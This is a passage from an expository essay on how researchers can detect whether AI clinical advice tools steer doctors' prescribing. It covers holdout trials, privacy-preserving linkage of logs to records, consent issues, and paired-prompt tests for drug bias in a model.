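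The silent logs were essential because only 60,041 of nearly 1.4 million orders qualified for a suggestion. If the suggestions had changed the choice of drug by two points among those orders, the change across all orders would have been less than 0.1 points. Even with the logs, the trial's confidence interval extended ten times as far on each side as the 0.25-point shift in the cautious estimate.

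### Obstacles

Operators control who is assigned to the control group, and a company paid to steer doctors has little reason to publish a test of that steering. Purdue considered such a test of Practice Fusion's alert, but the public learned of this only from the criminal charges. A hospital can control some assignments itself, as Penda did when it decided which clinicians would have AI Consult. But a hospital that uses OpenEvidence cannot choose at random which of its doctors see advertisements. Only OpenEvidence can do that, voluntarily or because a regulator requires it.

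Joining logs to prescriptions also raises privacy problems. Korom and colleagues removed patient and clinician identifiers from their research data, which protects patients' and clinicians' privacy but prevents anyone from joining the data to pharmacy records later.

Facebook faced a similar problem with voting records. The researchers' university had approved matching individuals directly, but Facebook asked for more protection. *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes how both sides combined each person's name and date of birth with the same random characters, converted the result into a code, and used the code to sort people into groups. The researchers counted the voters in each group and gave Facebook only the counts.

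Researchers can learn little about any member of a group from one count. But after many rounds with new random characters, a voter's groups have slightly higher counts on average, because the voter is always one of the people counted. The researchers could then classify people as voters or abstainers with an error rate that they set at 5%. If 5% of voters and 5% of abstainers are misclassified, the measured effect is about a tenth smaller than the true effect, and a study needs about 23% more people to detect it. This loss is small compared with the loss from guessing who was exposed.

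Consent is harder to resolve. Facebook's users took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*. NYU Langone treated its trial as quality improvement, so it needed neither individual consent nor review by an ethics board. The second Kenyan trial obtained written consent from patients and clinicians, and excluded 570 patients because their clinicians had not consented. Doctors who know that a trial is looking for slanted advice may also become more sceptical of the advice, which would hide the effect. NYU Langone told its doctors that the software was being introduced gradually, but not which group they were in.

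Steering can also be hard to detect in a trial when the advice differs between users, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average, as they can in the English practice totals. At NYU Langone, for example, the suggestions depended on each patient's insurance. If advertising is the cause, researchers can solve this by counting prescriptions for whichever drug was advertised, provided the logs record each advertisement. If the model itself is the cause, they must first find out which drug it favours for which patients.

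### Testing the model with paired prompts

Testers can answer that question with paired prompts, without any patients or doctors. They give a model the same case twice and change one detail, such as the patient's insurer or the presence of an advertisement, as Omar and colleagues did. If the recommendations differ consistently over many pairs, the detail caused the difference. This takes far fewer observations than a search of prescription records.

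The method finds only the effects of details the tester thinks to change. If training has made the model favor drug A, it will recommend A in both versions of the case, so comparing them won't reveal the preference. A tester could check for this by swapping the evidence for drugs A and B in the prompt while leaving their names in place. If the model still recommended A, it would be responding to the name rather than the evidence.

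Paired prompts also cannot show what doctors do with the advice. The Kenyan clinicians whose records Agweyu and colleagues reviewed usually left their notes unchanged after consulting the AI, but the Nigerian health workers often changed their prescriptions, so the same tilt could have very different effects in the two settings.

The two methods work best in sequence. Paired prompts can identify which drug the AI tilts toward or away from, and for which patients. Investigators can then use the choice of that drug as the only outcome in a holdout trial. If the trial shows no effect, they can use its confidence interval to judge whether doctors mostly ignored the tilt or the trial was too small to tell.
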